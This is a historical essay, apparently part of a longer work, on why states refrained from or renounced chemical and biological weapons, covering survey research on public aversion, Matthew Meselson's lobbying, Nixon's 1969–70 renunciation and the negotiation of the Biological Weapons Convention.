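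Gas would sometimes have been militarily useful in the Second World War. Price and Tannenwald name the beaches of Dunkirk and Normandy, where crowded troops were an easy target. Germany also had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders suspected that the Allies had them too, and by 1944 Allied bombers could reach any German city. Fear of retaliation therefore explains German restraint fairly well. Moral revulsion at gas is a poor explanation, because the same government was murdering people in gas chambers on an enormous scale.

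The British records fit a taboo in the strict sense just as poorly. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded study of gas attacks on Germany and told them it was absurd to bring morality into it. They advised against the attacks on military grounds, and Churchill gave way unconvinced, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors" at the same time. He had considered the option at length before professional advice and other people's scruples stopped him.

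The Pacific war is a better test of the norm. Gas would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. Japan had gas and had used it in China, but it could not have reached American cities, so Price and Tannenwald overstate the case only slightly when they say the United States faced no threat of retaliation there. President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 not to use gas first. After he died in 1945, American planners reconsidered using it in the invasion of Japan, which suggests that restraint had depended a good deal on his convictions.

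### Japan's biological attacks on China

From 1940, Japanese forces used biological weapons to spread plague and other diseases among Chinese civilians. Their main research centre for these weapons, Unit 731 in occupied Manchuria, killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. Japan had signed but not ratified the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of biological weapons. The ban may even have encouraged the programme. Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who founded it, reportedly argued that diplomats would not have prohibited biological weapons unless they worked.

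Deterrence easily explains this case, because China could not retaliate in kind. Disutility does not, since commanders continued the attacks even after a 1942 campaign infected their own troops. The unit called itself a department for epidemic prevention and water purification, and its staff destroyed the buildings in August 1945. This concealment is some sign of a norm, but armies also hide many things that nobody considers shameful. If the officers did feel a norm, it restrained none of them.

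Price's history of gas suggests one reason. European governments had long treated the rules of war as something "civilised" nations owed one another, and Italy justified its use of gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 by claiming that Ethiopians were not civilised. Price and Tannenwald think this distinction helped protect Europeans from gas and left others exposed to it. Japan's use of gas in China fits the pattern, although Japan was not a European power.

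The United States damaged the norm further after the war. American investigators wanted the results of the experiments on prisoners, which they could not have repeated at home, and they wanted to keep them from the Soviet Union. The occupation authorities gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in exchange for the data. When the Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese servicemen at Khabarovsk in 1949, American officials dismissed the trial as propaganda. Stigma depends on others being willing to impose it, and the government best placed to do so chose to get the data instead. It kept the deal secret for decades, partly to protect the information and presumably also because the deal was disgraceful.

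### Survey experiments

Archives show what a few leaders thought. Since about 2010, political scientists have also studied public opinion by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same imaginary crisis and comparing their answers.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) told Americans that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria and asked whether they would destroy the laboratory with nuclear or conventional weapons. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, about a fifth of respondents chose the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance was reduced to 45 percent, about half did. If most Americans had held a taboo, the odds should have made little difference. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judges it mainly by military results.

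*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) posed a far graver moral choice. As Washington Monthly describes it, the study gave three nationally representative groups mock news reports of a war with Iran, modelled on the last months of the war against Japan. Respondents could continue a ground invasion that would kill another 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When the toll rose to two million, about 48 percent still preferred it, and nearly 60 percent said they would approve if the president ordered it. The larger toll may have made so little difference partly because of psychic numbing, a dulling of feeling as the number of victims grows, which is one of the biases *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) investigates.

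Later work complicates this result but doesn't overturn it. Schwartz (2024) uses a 1950 planning paper to show that American officials had long assumed foreign publics would object to nuclear use more than Americans would. His experiments in the United States and India, summarised in Lawfare, found that people supported a nuclear strike by an allied or partner country as readily as one by their own. Between 37 and 54 percent favoured a strike by an ally or partner. However, none of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had no nuclear retaliation to fear. Other researchers found that mentioning international law may lower support.

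Fewer studies have examined chemical and biological weapons. In *The lesser evil?*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023) surveyed 2,350 Americans and Britons and found more aversion to chemical strikes than to nuclear ones, although respondents knew that nuclear weapons were more destructive. Allison and colleagues included biological weapons in a survey of 1,046 American adults in January 2023. They described military strikes and randomly varied the weapon, expected civilian deaths and effectiveness, so that they could measure the influence of each separately. Deaths mattered most, but the type of weapon mattered even when deaths and effectiveness were the same. Respondents preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. They often accepted a less effective or deadlier strike to avoid a weapon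 they disliked.

This is good evidence that Americans hold a norm against biological weapons, and it is hard to explain by military results alone. The norm falls short of a taboo because respondents still considered military results. The two surveys differ on whether chemical or nuclear weapons are worse, so the ranking probably depends on how researchers asked the question.

Some survey respondents also give the answer they think they ought to give. To test for this, Blair and colleagues asked people how many statements on a list they agreed with, but not which ones. Some respondents' lists included an extra statement about using chemical weapons, so the difference between the two groups' averages showed what share of people agreed with it. In three experiments, between 10 and 17 percent of Americans misstated their view when asked directly. These people feel the stigma but do not believe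 in the norm, and by hiding their view they make the norm look more widely shared than it is.

### From public opinion to leaders' decisions

None of these respondents will ever order an attack. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, found substantial differences between elites and the public, so researchers cannot infer a government's views from a poll of its citizens. The scenarios are also artificial. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that they leave out real political stakes, and based their own experiment on Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. *Nuclear Shibboleths* goes further and calls the whole approach theoretically flawed for explaining why states have not used nuclear weapons.

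Public opinion can still affect what leaders do. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which politicians changed their views on foreign policy after seeing polls, and others in which public opposition made military officers more reluctant to recommend force. Eisenhower faced similar pressure in 1953. The surveys suggest that this pressure is less dependable than he supposed, since many Americans come to support a nuclear strike once they hear that it will save soldiers or work better than the alternative.

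The public has less chance to exert pressure over biological weapons than over nuclear ones. A nuclear attack would be impossible to hide, but a government can develop germ weapons in secret and might pass off an attack as a natural outbreak. Voters cannot object to a programme they have never heard of, so restraint depends more on the scientists, officers and officials who know about it.

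## Scientific advocacy and the American renunciation of 1969–70

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons. This was a unilateral renunciation, since no treaty required it and no other country had offered anything in return. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had worked towards it for six years. His campaign is the best-documented case of scientists lobbying against a weapon, because historians can check his recollections against officials' minutes and memoranda from the time.

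### A cheap weapon of mass destruction

In the summer of 1963 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired Meselson to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about them and asked to study biological weapons instead. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland, he saw a building where the army made anthrax bacteria and asked why. Meselson recalls in the Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019) that his guide said biological weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones.

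Meselson thought the low cost of biological weapons was the best reason for the United States to stop developing them. It was one of the few countries that could afford nuclear weapons, so it benefited as long as weapons of mass destruction stayed expensive. By developing a cheap substitute, it was paying to undermine its own advantage. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he compares the project to making hydrogen bombs for a dollar apiece.

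Meselson thought any thoughtful person would accept this argument, and an official could do so without finding germ warfare repugnant. He also opposed germ warfare because he hated to see biology put to such a use and feared a kind of war, with no clear beginning or end, in which countries secretly damaged one another's health and crops.

Meselson argued that Washington could hardly press other countries to give up germ warfare while it ran a programme of its own. This was his answer to the objection that poorer countries might discover the possibilities of germ warfare whatever the United States did. The Soviet Union was a harder problem because it could afford both nuclear and biological weapons. Both superpowers had advanced biological capabilities by the late 1960s, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009).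 For the Soviet case, Meselson relied on the argument he put to the Senate in 1969, that a country with nuclear weapons had no use for a less predictable weapon.

### Meselson's method

Meselson first approached McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, who had hired him at Harvard. Bundy promised to keep biological weapons out of the war plans, but the army kept developing the weapons. Meselson then wrote out a list of steps, like a biologist's protocol for an experiment.

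The list began with the question of who could stop the programme, which only the president could do. But a president who overrules all his advisers looks foolish if the decision turns out badly, so Meselson set out to reach those advisers, including the secretaries of state and defence, the head of the CIA and the officials just below them. Many of Kennedy's appointees had come from Harvard and were willing to see Meselson, a Harvard professor.

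Meselson's most useful contact was Henry Kissinger, who worked in the building next to his. The two men ate in the same lunch room, and Meselson attended the arms control seminar that Kissinger started in 1966. After Nixon chose Kissinger as his national security adviser, Meselson and Kissinger ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

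Meselson also built contacts in Congress, mostly among the young assistants who drafted speeches and bills. They were easy to meet with because they always needed material for their employers. He got to know Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and invited him to brief it in a closed session. The committee later published the testimony without its classified parts.

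Meselson took a different approach with the people who ran the weapons programme. He thought it pointless to ask them privately to give up their life's work, so he debated them in public. He studied the science and history of the weapons until he could show that he knew more than they did. He admits that this was a "slightly underhanded" way to win an argument, because it made the programme's defenders look less wise to an audience without necessarily proving them wrong.

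To reach a wider public, Meselson went to Howard Simons, an editor at the *Washington Post*, who wrote down the names of about 30 science reporters around the country. These reporters had to fill their science pages every week and welcomed a subject that grabbed attention. Meselson met or telephoned all of them, and many articles followed.

Yet he told Statecraft that it is safest to say little about biological weapons, because a warning may interest someone who has never thought of using them. He said he had written mostly for private circulation and had never published an article on how terrible the weapons were. His briefing of 30 reporters was consistent with this caution only if they wrote about the folly of American policy and not about what germs could do, and they had good reason to write about both.

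The last step was to write for the president. Meselson believed that a paper telling a president what to do would fail, because a president faces several options and wants help choosing among them. The paper therefore had to give the best case for and against each option in very few pages. An adviser could also pass on such a paper without appearing to take a side. The first one Meselson wrote for Kissinger concerned the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had signed but never ratified. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates it to September 1969 and gives its length as 13 pages.

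Meselson advises other campaigners to "go to the top", but he doubts that most of them can. He is not sure that he could have done it himself without his friendship with Kissinger.

### The petition to President Johnson

Meselson and his colleagues had already tried a more open approach, a petition for scientists to sign. They began collecting signatures in 1966 and delivered the petition to the White House on 14 February 1967. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the memorandum that Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, wrote that afternoon. More than 5,000 scientists and physicians had signed, including 127 members of the National Academy of Sciences. They asked Johnson to order a White House study of chemical and biological weapons policy, to stop using chemicals against people and crops in Vietnam, and to declare that the United States would not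 be the first to use chemical or biological weapons. A covering letter urged him to join the Geneva Protocol.

Hornig, the science adviser, assured Johnson that the petition, signed by five thousand people, was not simply a disguised attack on his Vietnam policy. He recommended a public promise of no first use that left out riot gases and herbicides, the chemicals American forces were using in Vietnam. In March the White House sent a draft to the State and Defense Departments. The State Department agreed with one small change of wording, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, objected that a public statement would close off options for the president. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, also advised against it, and Johnson made no statement.

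Nixon later granted much of what the scientists had asked for. He ordered a study, repeated the promise not to use lethal chemicals first and sent the Geneva Protocol to the Senate, though the United States kept using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. He went further than the petition by renouncing biological weapons. According to Hornig's summary, the petition had asked only for limits on their use.

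### From Laird's request to the announcement

Chemical and biological weapons were already a public embarrassment when Nixon took office in January 1969. In 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah had killed about 3,000 sheep. In February 1969 NBC broadcast a television documentary on the chemical and biological programmes, which alarmed Congressman Richard McCarthy, who had known nothing about them. On 7 April a *New York Times* editorial quoted in CBW Events urged Congress to take down the "Please Do Not Disturb" sign and review the programme.

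On 30 April Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, asked for a review by the National Security Council, where the president and his senior officials settle foreign and defence policy. According to the notes published with Kissinger's *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969), Laird was worried about the programmes' structure, the policy behind them and the government's "public posture". Meselson briefed Fulbright's committee the same day, so his testimony is very unlikely to have prompted Laird's request.

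Kissinger replied that he shared Laird's concerns. On 28 May he issued the memorandum, NSSM 59, which ordered a study of the threat, existing policy and the alternatives. The study was due on 5 September but ran late. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an annotated list of the documents, shows that officials were waiting for the Pentagon.

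Pentagon officials disagreed about the biological programme. The Joint Chiefs wrote a paper in favour of keeping it and expanding the chemical programme, so that the United States could answer a Soviet attack in kind. The Office of Systems Analysis, whose civilian staff judged whether weapons were worth their cost, wrote another that proposed keeping only the research needed for defence. This second paper largely followed a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee. The committee, whose work Meselson took part in, had found biological weapons unpredictable, hard to store and slow to act, and therefore of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. Laird withdrew the Joint Chiefs' paper.

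Events outside the review helped the critics. In July, newspapers reported a chemical weapon accident at an American base on Okinawa. The Japanese government had not known that the United States kept such weapons there. That month, Britain proposed a treaty banning only biological weapons. In August, the Senate moved, with Laird's support, to restrict the storage and disposal of chemical and biological weapons.

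When officials finally compared their views, the National Security Council staff reported that the United States had no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical or biological weapons. The council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) records that on 30 October Kissinger's group decided to group eleven issues under three headings. Biological weapons got their own heading, so Nixon could decide on them without settling the future of nerve gas.

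Kissinger put four options on biological weapons to Nixon on 17 November:

1. Keep both lethal weapons and incapacitating ones, which make people ill without usually killing them.
2. Keep only the incapacitating weapons.
3. Keep no weapons, but continue research for both attack and defence.
4. Keep no weapons, and do research only for defence and to guard against technological surprise.

Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the fourth option, and Kissinger recommended it.

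The council met the next afternoon. Nixon called the subject difficult and unpleasant, and said that "we have little real knowledge" of it. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the existing arsenal as a cheap deterrent. Agents and delivery systems cost seven million dollars a year, and a closed production plant would take two or three years to reopen. But he also said that the United States would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons, which left little role for biological weapons.

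Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, doubted the value of biological weapons for retaliation, because an attack might take two weeks to show its effects and a reply in kind another two. Wheeler then conceded that the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and that he could accept a minimal defensive research programme. Later in the meeting, Laird said that biological weapons had no deterrent value and that the United States should renounce them. Nixon asked for a positive public statement that would present the decision as an example of leadership.

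Nixon announced the renunciation on 25 November 1969. The formal order, Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, also committed the government to support the principles of the British draft treaty. The United States would keep its chemical weapons to deter and answer chemical attacks. The order banned the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" from official use. Laird had been asking for this since the summer because he thought the phrase made people treat two very different programmes as one.

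### The toxin decision

Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins. The army regarded them as chemical weapons, which Nixon had kept. Others considered them biological because bacteria produced them. When a reporter raised the question at a briefing, Meselson recalls, Kissinger had to ask what toxins were. The minutes that Mauroni reprints from a meeting on toxins on 29 January 1970 show Kissinger asking again, first for a definition of a toxin and then of a disease, and getting poor answers.

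Kissinger had ordered a separate review of toxins on 31 December. The stakes were small because, according to a note from his aide Michael Guhin quoted in the State Department's *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, the United States was producing toxins only for research and development. Under the review's three options, the government could keep the right to make and stockpile all toxins, keep it only for those that chemists could synthesise without bacteria, or limit itself to defensive research.

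At the January meeting Kissinger came to doubt that toxin weapons would be useful. Gas masks gave good protection against toxins, so the weapons would work best in a surprise attack, but the United States had promised not to use chemical weapons first. Toxins would also be a poor weapon for retaliation, because an enemy that had used them would presumably have masks.

*What Policy for Toxins?*, a paper by Meselson, argued for giving up toxins however they were made, partly because a rule based on who had made a poison, rather than on what it was, would confuse everybody. By Meselson's account, Kissinger recommended the middle option to Nixon, who was at Key Biscayne, Florida. That evening Kissinger could not find Meselson's paper and telephoned Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist and a friend of both men, for a copy. Doty could not find his either. Later that night Kissinger called back to say that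 they had found the paper and that Nixon had chosen to renounce all toxins because of it. The White House announced the decision on 14 February 1970.

Kissinger reportedly said that the section of Meselson's paper on the president's authority and credibility was what persuaded Nixon. Meselson normally kept politics out of such papers, but in this section he included a question from a *Washington Post* editorial about how the president could renounce one horror and then embrace botulism, the disease that botulinum toxin causes.

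Meselson was not there when Nixon decided. He says in one interview that Kissinger told Doty Nixon's reason by telephone, and in the other that Kissinger later told Meselson himself. Both versions rest on Kissinger's word, and Kissinger may have wanted to please a friend. Meselson's accounts of the editorial also differ. He told the Future of Life Institute that it contrasted botulism with typhoid, but told Statecraft that it contrasted botulism with nerve gas, which Nixon had not given up. The president's travel record shows only that he spoke to Kissinger for about eight minutes that evening before going to a film. Still, the account fits the November minutes, in which Nixon said that public relations were very important.

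### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

Nixon said publicly that he was renouncing biological weapons because they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. In *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Tucker calls this demonstrably false. Field trials had shown that the American weapons behaved fairly predictably, and none of the germs in the arsenal spread from person to person. Nixon's statement may still have been true of biological weapons in general.

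The same review covered chemical and biological weapons, and Nixon kept the chemical ones. If public protest had decided the matter, he should have given up nerve gas first, because the dead sheep, the Okinawa accident and the spraying in Vietnam all involved chemicals. His advisers distinguished between the two on military grounds. Wheeler, Laird and DuBridge all thought that chemical weapons deterred a chemical attack, but only Wheeler claimed that biological weapons had much deterrent value, and he did not insist.

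Meselson's account supports this. He says that hardly anyone in the services had wanted biological weapons. An army development command produced them and then had to find a service willing to buy them. The air force could not calculate how many aircraft an attack would need, and the army feared for its own soldiers. His account is believable partly because it makes his own achievement look smaller. The Joint Chiefs did defend the programme on paper, but Meselson thinks they opposed giving up anything, for fear of setting a precedent.

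The decision came in 1969 because leaving the programme alone had become politically harder. Low military value cannot explain the timing, as the United States had possessed nuclear weapons since 1945 and germs had always been slow to act. Tucker doubts that the sheep deaths mattered much, because a chemical agent caused them, but the public did not separate the two kinds of weapon. Laird complained to the council that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare as well. Giving up biological weapons might protect chemical weapons, which the Pentagon valued more. Tucker suggests that Nixon also hoped to deflect criticism of the war in Vietnam. If the plan was to protect chemical weapons, it worked badly. Mauroni notes that Congress went on treating the two together, and the modernisation of chemical weapons ran into serious trouble.

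The British draft treaty probably made the decision more attractive without causing it. Kissinger's paper pointed out that the United States could support the draft only if it confined itself to defensive research, so that option had a diplomatic benefit. But Philip Farley of the arms control agency told the council that it first had to decide what security required. Kissinger's paper also recorded the view that considering the draft was not urgent.

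The influence of the scientists is harder to isolate because their arguments reached Nixon through other people. DuBridge's doubts about retaliation closely resembled those of the Science Advisory Committee, and the Systems Analysis paper gave Laird grounds to overrule the Joint Chiefs. But Meselson's argument about cheap weapons appears neither in Kissinger's summary of the case for ending the programme nor in the minutes of the November meeting. Tucker thinks it plausible that fear of a "poor man's atomic bomb" lay behind the decision, and that Nixon played down the weapons' usefulness to discourage other countries from acquiring them. However, officials hiding that motive from other countries could still have recorded it in their own top-secret minutes. The argument may have reached Kissinger privately, in Meselson's papers, but according to the records the government acted on the claim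 that germ weapons were of little use.

Those two arguments are in tension. A cheap weapon of mass destruction is dangerous in other hands only if it works, and the Science Advisory Committee argued that biological weapons did not work well enough. Both arguments can be true if armed forces need predictable results and a poorer state or a terrorist group does not. A campaigner still has to choose which one to stress, because an official who concludes that biological weapons are useless has little reason to fear that others will want them.

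Morality hardly came up in the November meeting. Laird came closest to a moral objection the evening before, when he told Kissinger by telephone that "biological warfare cannot be supported by anyone" while complaining that the review had overlooked public affairs. He treated the stigma against biological weapons as other people's view, which a politician had to take into account, much as Eisenhower had treated the stigma against nuclear weapons in 1953.

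The scientists had the most influence on the decision about toxins, where the stakes were lowest. Nixon might well have given up germ weapons without them, since his Secretary of Defense wanted to and his generals barely resisted. On toxins, if Meselson is right about what Kissinger recommended, one short paper persuaded Nixon to reject his own adviser's recommendation. By Meselson's account, Nixon hardly cared about toxins, which made him easy to persuade. Meselson says that no one person could have done any of this, and credits colleagues on both sides of the Atlantic, especially Julian Robinson, a British historian of these weapons.

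### What a renunciation can do and a treaty cannot

Nixon could act quickly because a renunciation did not require him to bargain with Moscow or wait for the Senate, and he announced his decision six months after ordering the review. He also did not have to solve the problem of verification. Kissinger's paper criticised the British draft for not providing for on-site inspections, but a government that does not need a weapon can give it up whether or not others follow.

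Renouncing a weapon can also make it less attractive to other states. Ed Regis, a historian of the American programme, called Nixon's decision naive and one of the great failures of recent politics, because the Soviet Union kept its own weapons. Tucker finds this too harsh. He thinks many more states would have pursued biological weapons if the United States had not discredited them by giving up its own. Nobody can test that claim, but it is at least consistent with Meselson's view that the United States could not credibly object to other countries' programmes while it had its own.

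A renunciation influences other governments only if they believe it. In January 1970 Kissinger asked whether the other side could tell a defensive research programme from a full one. An admiral replied that it could not without fairly thorough inspection, and Soviet officials did doubt the American announcement. Visible steps make a renunciation a little more credible. By then Fort Detrick had cut its biological research by about a third, and in 1971 the government turned the weapons plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas over to civilian research on poisons. Closing a plant also makes a renunciation slower to reverse, as Wheeler had complained.

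A later president could have reversed Nixon's decision with another memorandum, and it bound only the United States. A treaty binds all its parties and gives each one grounds to complain when another breaks it. Meselson wanted a treaty for that reason, although he expected that some states might cheat.

He also learned from a former Soviet arms negotiator how an unverified treaty might restrain a government from within. The negotiator imagined a committee discussing whether to start a secret biological weapons programme. The soldiers are in favour, and nobody expects inspectors. Then someone from the foreign ministry asks what will happen to the government's other negotiations if foreigners find out that its leader lied to them. The American renunciation gave Soviet officials no such argument, because the Soviet Union had not yet renounced the weapons itself.

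## How the Biological Weapons Convention was negotiated

After Nixon's announcement, Canada, Sweden and Britain declared that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any. Like Nixon's decision, these promises were easy to withdraw. A treaty states publicly what counts as a breach, gives its parties grounds to complain about one another, obliges each of them to change its own law and gives them a place to meet.

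During the Korean War, no treaty obliged either side to cooperate with an international investigation of alleged germ warfare. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Geneva Protocol*, the Communist side accused the United States of germ warfare but rejected American proposals for an investigation. National bans on biological weapons depend less on a treaty than such investigations do. France refused to sign the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1972 but banned biological weapons at home that June.

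### The British proposal

In August 1967 a British diplomat in New York wrote to a professor who had proposed a treaty on germ warfare. The diplomat agreed that disarmament ought to be easier in this field than in others, but feared that the Soviet Union would never accept as much inspection as the United States would require (UK Mission to the United Nations, 1967).

On 6 August 1968 the British government submitted a working paper to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the Geneva forum where the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired arms talks. The paper proposed dealing with biological weapons before chemical ones. On 10 July 1969 Fred Mulley, the British disarmament minister, followed it with a full draft treaty. He told Parliament that the draft would ban the use, production and possession of biological weapons (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*). The draft did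 not provide for inspections.

James Leonard, the head of the American delegation, later recalled that most delegations received the proposal coldly. His own government was undecided. CBW Events quotes him telling the committee a week before the draft appeared that "we are not clear in our own minds" whether a separate biological treaty was desirable. Nixon's renunciation that November settled the American position, and Leonard's delegation began seeking support for the British approach.

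### Separating biological from chemical weapons

On 19 September 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies made a counterproposal at the UN General Assembly, a draft treaty that would have banned the production and possession of both chemical and biological weapons. Soviet diplomats pointed out that the 1925 Geneva Protocol and the General Assembly's own resolutions had always treated the two together. They also warned that a treaty on biological weapons alone might intensify the chemical arms race. Many non-aligned countries, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, also preferred a single treaty.

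According to the State Department's history of the talks, the United States replied that governments valued chemical and biological weapons differently. Armies had used gas in modern wars, and many states kept stocks to deter or answer an attack. They would not give these up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. Biological weapons presented "less intractable problems", so a ban on them should not have to wait for one on chemical weapons.

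Toxins did not fit clearly on either side of this division. In November 1969 the British government still regarded them as chemical, because they do not multiply, but it was willing to include them if enough states wanted it to. Sweden proposed their inclusion in April 1970, two months after Nixon had given up toxin weapons. NZPA-Reuter's *Germ Warfare Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment* reported that the United States tabled an amendment on 30 June and that Britain accepted it in July.

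Negotiating the biological ban separately allowed it to go ahead when a chemical ban was out of reach. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) was not ready until 1993, so a joint treaty might have taken another two decades. But the BWC, unlike the CWC, has no inspectors. If diplomats had kept the two bans together, the states that insisted on inspections for chemical weapons might have obtained them for biological weapons as well. To reassure critics of the separation, the drafters included Article IX, which obliges the parties to continue negotiating in good faith towards a chemical ban but sets no deadline.

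### The Soviet reversal

The talks made little progress in 1970. Then, on 30 March 1971, the Soviet delegate Alexei Roshchin presented a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins.

Kissinger's aide Michael Guhin explained the Soviet shift to him the same day. Roshchin had hinted earlier that Moscow might move once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol. Guhin, in *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, inferred that the Soviet government now expected ratification fairly soon. CBW Events' *March 2021 selections* (2021) cites a press report that Moscow had clearly timed the announcement for the opening of the Communist Party Congress, where disarmament was on the agenda. The congress may explain why Roshchin spoke that day, but it hardly explains why the policy changed. Guhin's explanation is more plausible, though he was guessing at Soviet motives from outside.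 The Soviet government also gave up little by making the concession, since there would be no inspections and it would soon expand its own programme in secret.

The American and Soviet delegates then worked out a common text, which they submitted on 5 August 1971 as separate but identical drafts. Britain, whose proposal had started the talks, declined to sponsor it and joined Canada in asking for changes. The committee finished its work on 28 September.

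### What Britain gave up

The final treaty resembled the British draft in its main purpose, but it descended from the Soviet text. The table compares the three versions.

| Subject | British draft, 1969 | Soviet-bloc draft, March 1971 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Biological; toxins added in 1970 | Biological and toxin | Biological and toxin |
| Use in war | Expressly banned | Left to the Geneva Protocol | Left to the Geneva Protocol |
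| Complaints of use | Investigation through the UN Secretary-General | No role for the Secretary-General | Complaint to the Security Council about any breach |
| Help for a victim | Included | Left out | Included, if the Security Council finds that a violation has put the state in danger |
| Peaceful cooperation | Left out | Included | Included and widened |

On 9 March 1971, the Swedish delegate Alva Myrdal had argued against mentioning the use of biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol already banned it, she said, and any improvement to that ban belonged in the laws of war, not in a disarmament treaty. Roshchin's draft took the same approach and added an article preserving every obligation under the Protocol, which he described as containing generally recognised rules of international law.

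If a new treaty repeated only part of an old ban, a government might conclude that the rest no longer mattered. France worried that the convention could weaken the Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons, even though the final text did not ban use. But an absolute ban on use would have removed the reservations under which states claimed a right to retaliate, as the MP Greville Janner pointed out in Hansard (1971). He asked the government to restore both the ban and the Secretary-General's investigations. The minister Joseph Godber replied that the text was "the best available compromise" and that reopening it could put the treaty at risk.

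Negotiators restored the duty to help a victim late in the talks, according to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018). That duty goes back to Britain's 1968 paper. The parties later agreed at their review conferences that any use of biological weapons would violate Article I. This matters most for BWC parties outside the Geneva Protocol, of which Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, a Russian professor of international law, counted 38 in January 2021.

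The loss of the investigation procedure was more serious. The British draft had created it to investigate the use of weapons, so it no longer had a purpose once the ban on use was dropped from the treaty. Complaints went to the Security Council instead, where a permanent member could block them. The General Assembly did not give the Secretary-General a way to investigate alleged use under the Geneva Protocol until 1987.

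### The argument for a ban without inspections

The diplomat in New York was right about Soviet resistance to inspection but wrong to assume that the Americans would insist on it. The Americans gave way as much because of the kind of weapon involved as because compliance was hard to check.

George Thomson had given Parliament the practical reason for not insisting on inspections in November 1969 (Hansard, *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*). Inspectors would have to intrude so far into biological facilities that many states would refuse them, so a government that insisted on inspections would probably get no treaty. Even if it got one, inspectors could not guarantee that nobody was producing weapons in secret.

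In December 1974, Fred Iklé, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate why the risk was acceptable. In his *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, he admitted that it would be hard to verify compliance in closed societies, particularly compliance with the ban on developing weapons. But he considered the weapons' military value "dubious at best", so the United States was not giving up anything it needed, and verification mattered less. He also said that there was no military experience with them, but he overlooked Japan's attacks on China.

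Nuclear weapons strengthened the argument. Nixon's generals had already expected to answer a biological attack with conventional or nuclear force, so the United States could have responded even if the Soviet Union had kept a hidden stockpile. The United States had also destroyed its own biological weapons by then. Iklé said that if it stayed out of the treaty, it would lose the benefit of having other countries legally committed to the same restraint.

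Waiting for a treaty with inspections was also risky. Iklé feared that as biology advanced, governments would suspect one another of abusing it and might start competing secretly in a science that would otherwise stay open. He also considered biological weapons particularly repugnant, which was a moral reason to ban them even if no one could verify compliance.

This argument was strong for the United States in 1974 but weaker for a country without nuclear weapons, which could not threaten a cheating neighbour in the same way and might have to rely on a divided Security Council. The argument could also weaken over time. Iklé thought biological weapons were of little use, but he worried that new biology would make states compete for them. If science made them more useful, states would gain more by cheating, and the treaty would still have no inspectors.

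Some governments objected early on. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the convention by 110 votes to 0 in December 1971, partly because it found the international controls inadequate. China, which had taken no part in the negotiations, called the convention a "sham" in 1972 and criticised it for leaving out chemical weapons.

Other treaties of the period did include verification. Tuzmukhamedov notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, while the treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America set up its own agency. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's nuclear missiles with satellites and radar, without needing access to the other's territory. Those methods would have helped little with biological weapons, since satellite images cannot show what is growing inside a fermenter.

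The most damaging objection to the BWC is that the Soviet Union, a major power, signed it and then ignored it for years. This does not show that refusing the treaty would have been better. Without the BWC the Soviet programme would have been lawful, and even inspectors might have failed to find it. Iklé warned the senators against treating the convention as a precedent for agreements on weapons without these special features.

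### Article X and the price of wide membership

Negotiators offered access to peaceful biology to make the ban more attractive to states that had never planned to build the weapons. *BWC Article X* (2025), a study based on interviews with delegations and outside experts, traces this offer to the Soviet-bloc draft of 1971, which took much of its language from the NPT. Non-aligned countries then added a duty to cooperate in developing and applying new discoveries. Nobody seems to have objected much, and Article X attracted little attention for years.

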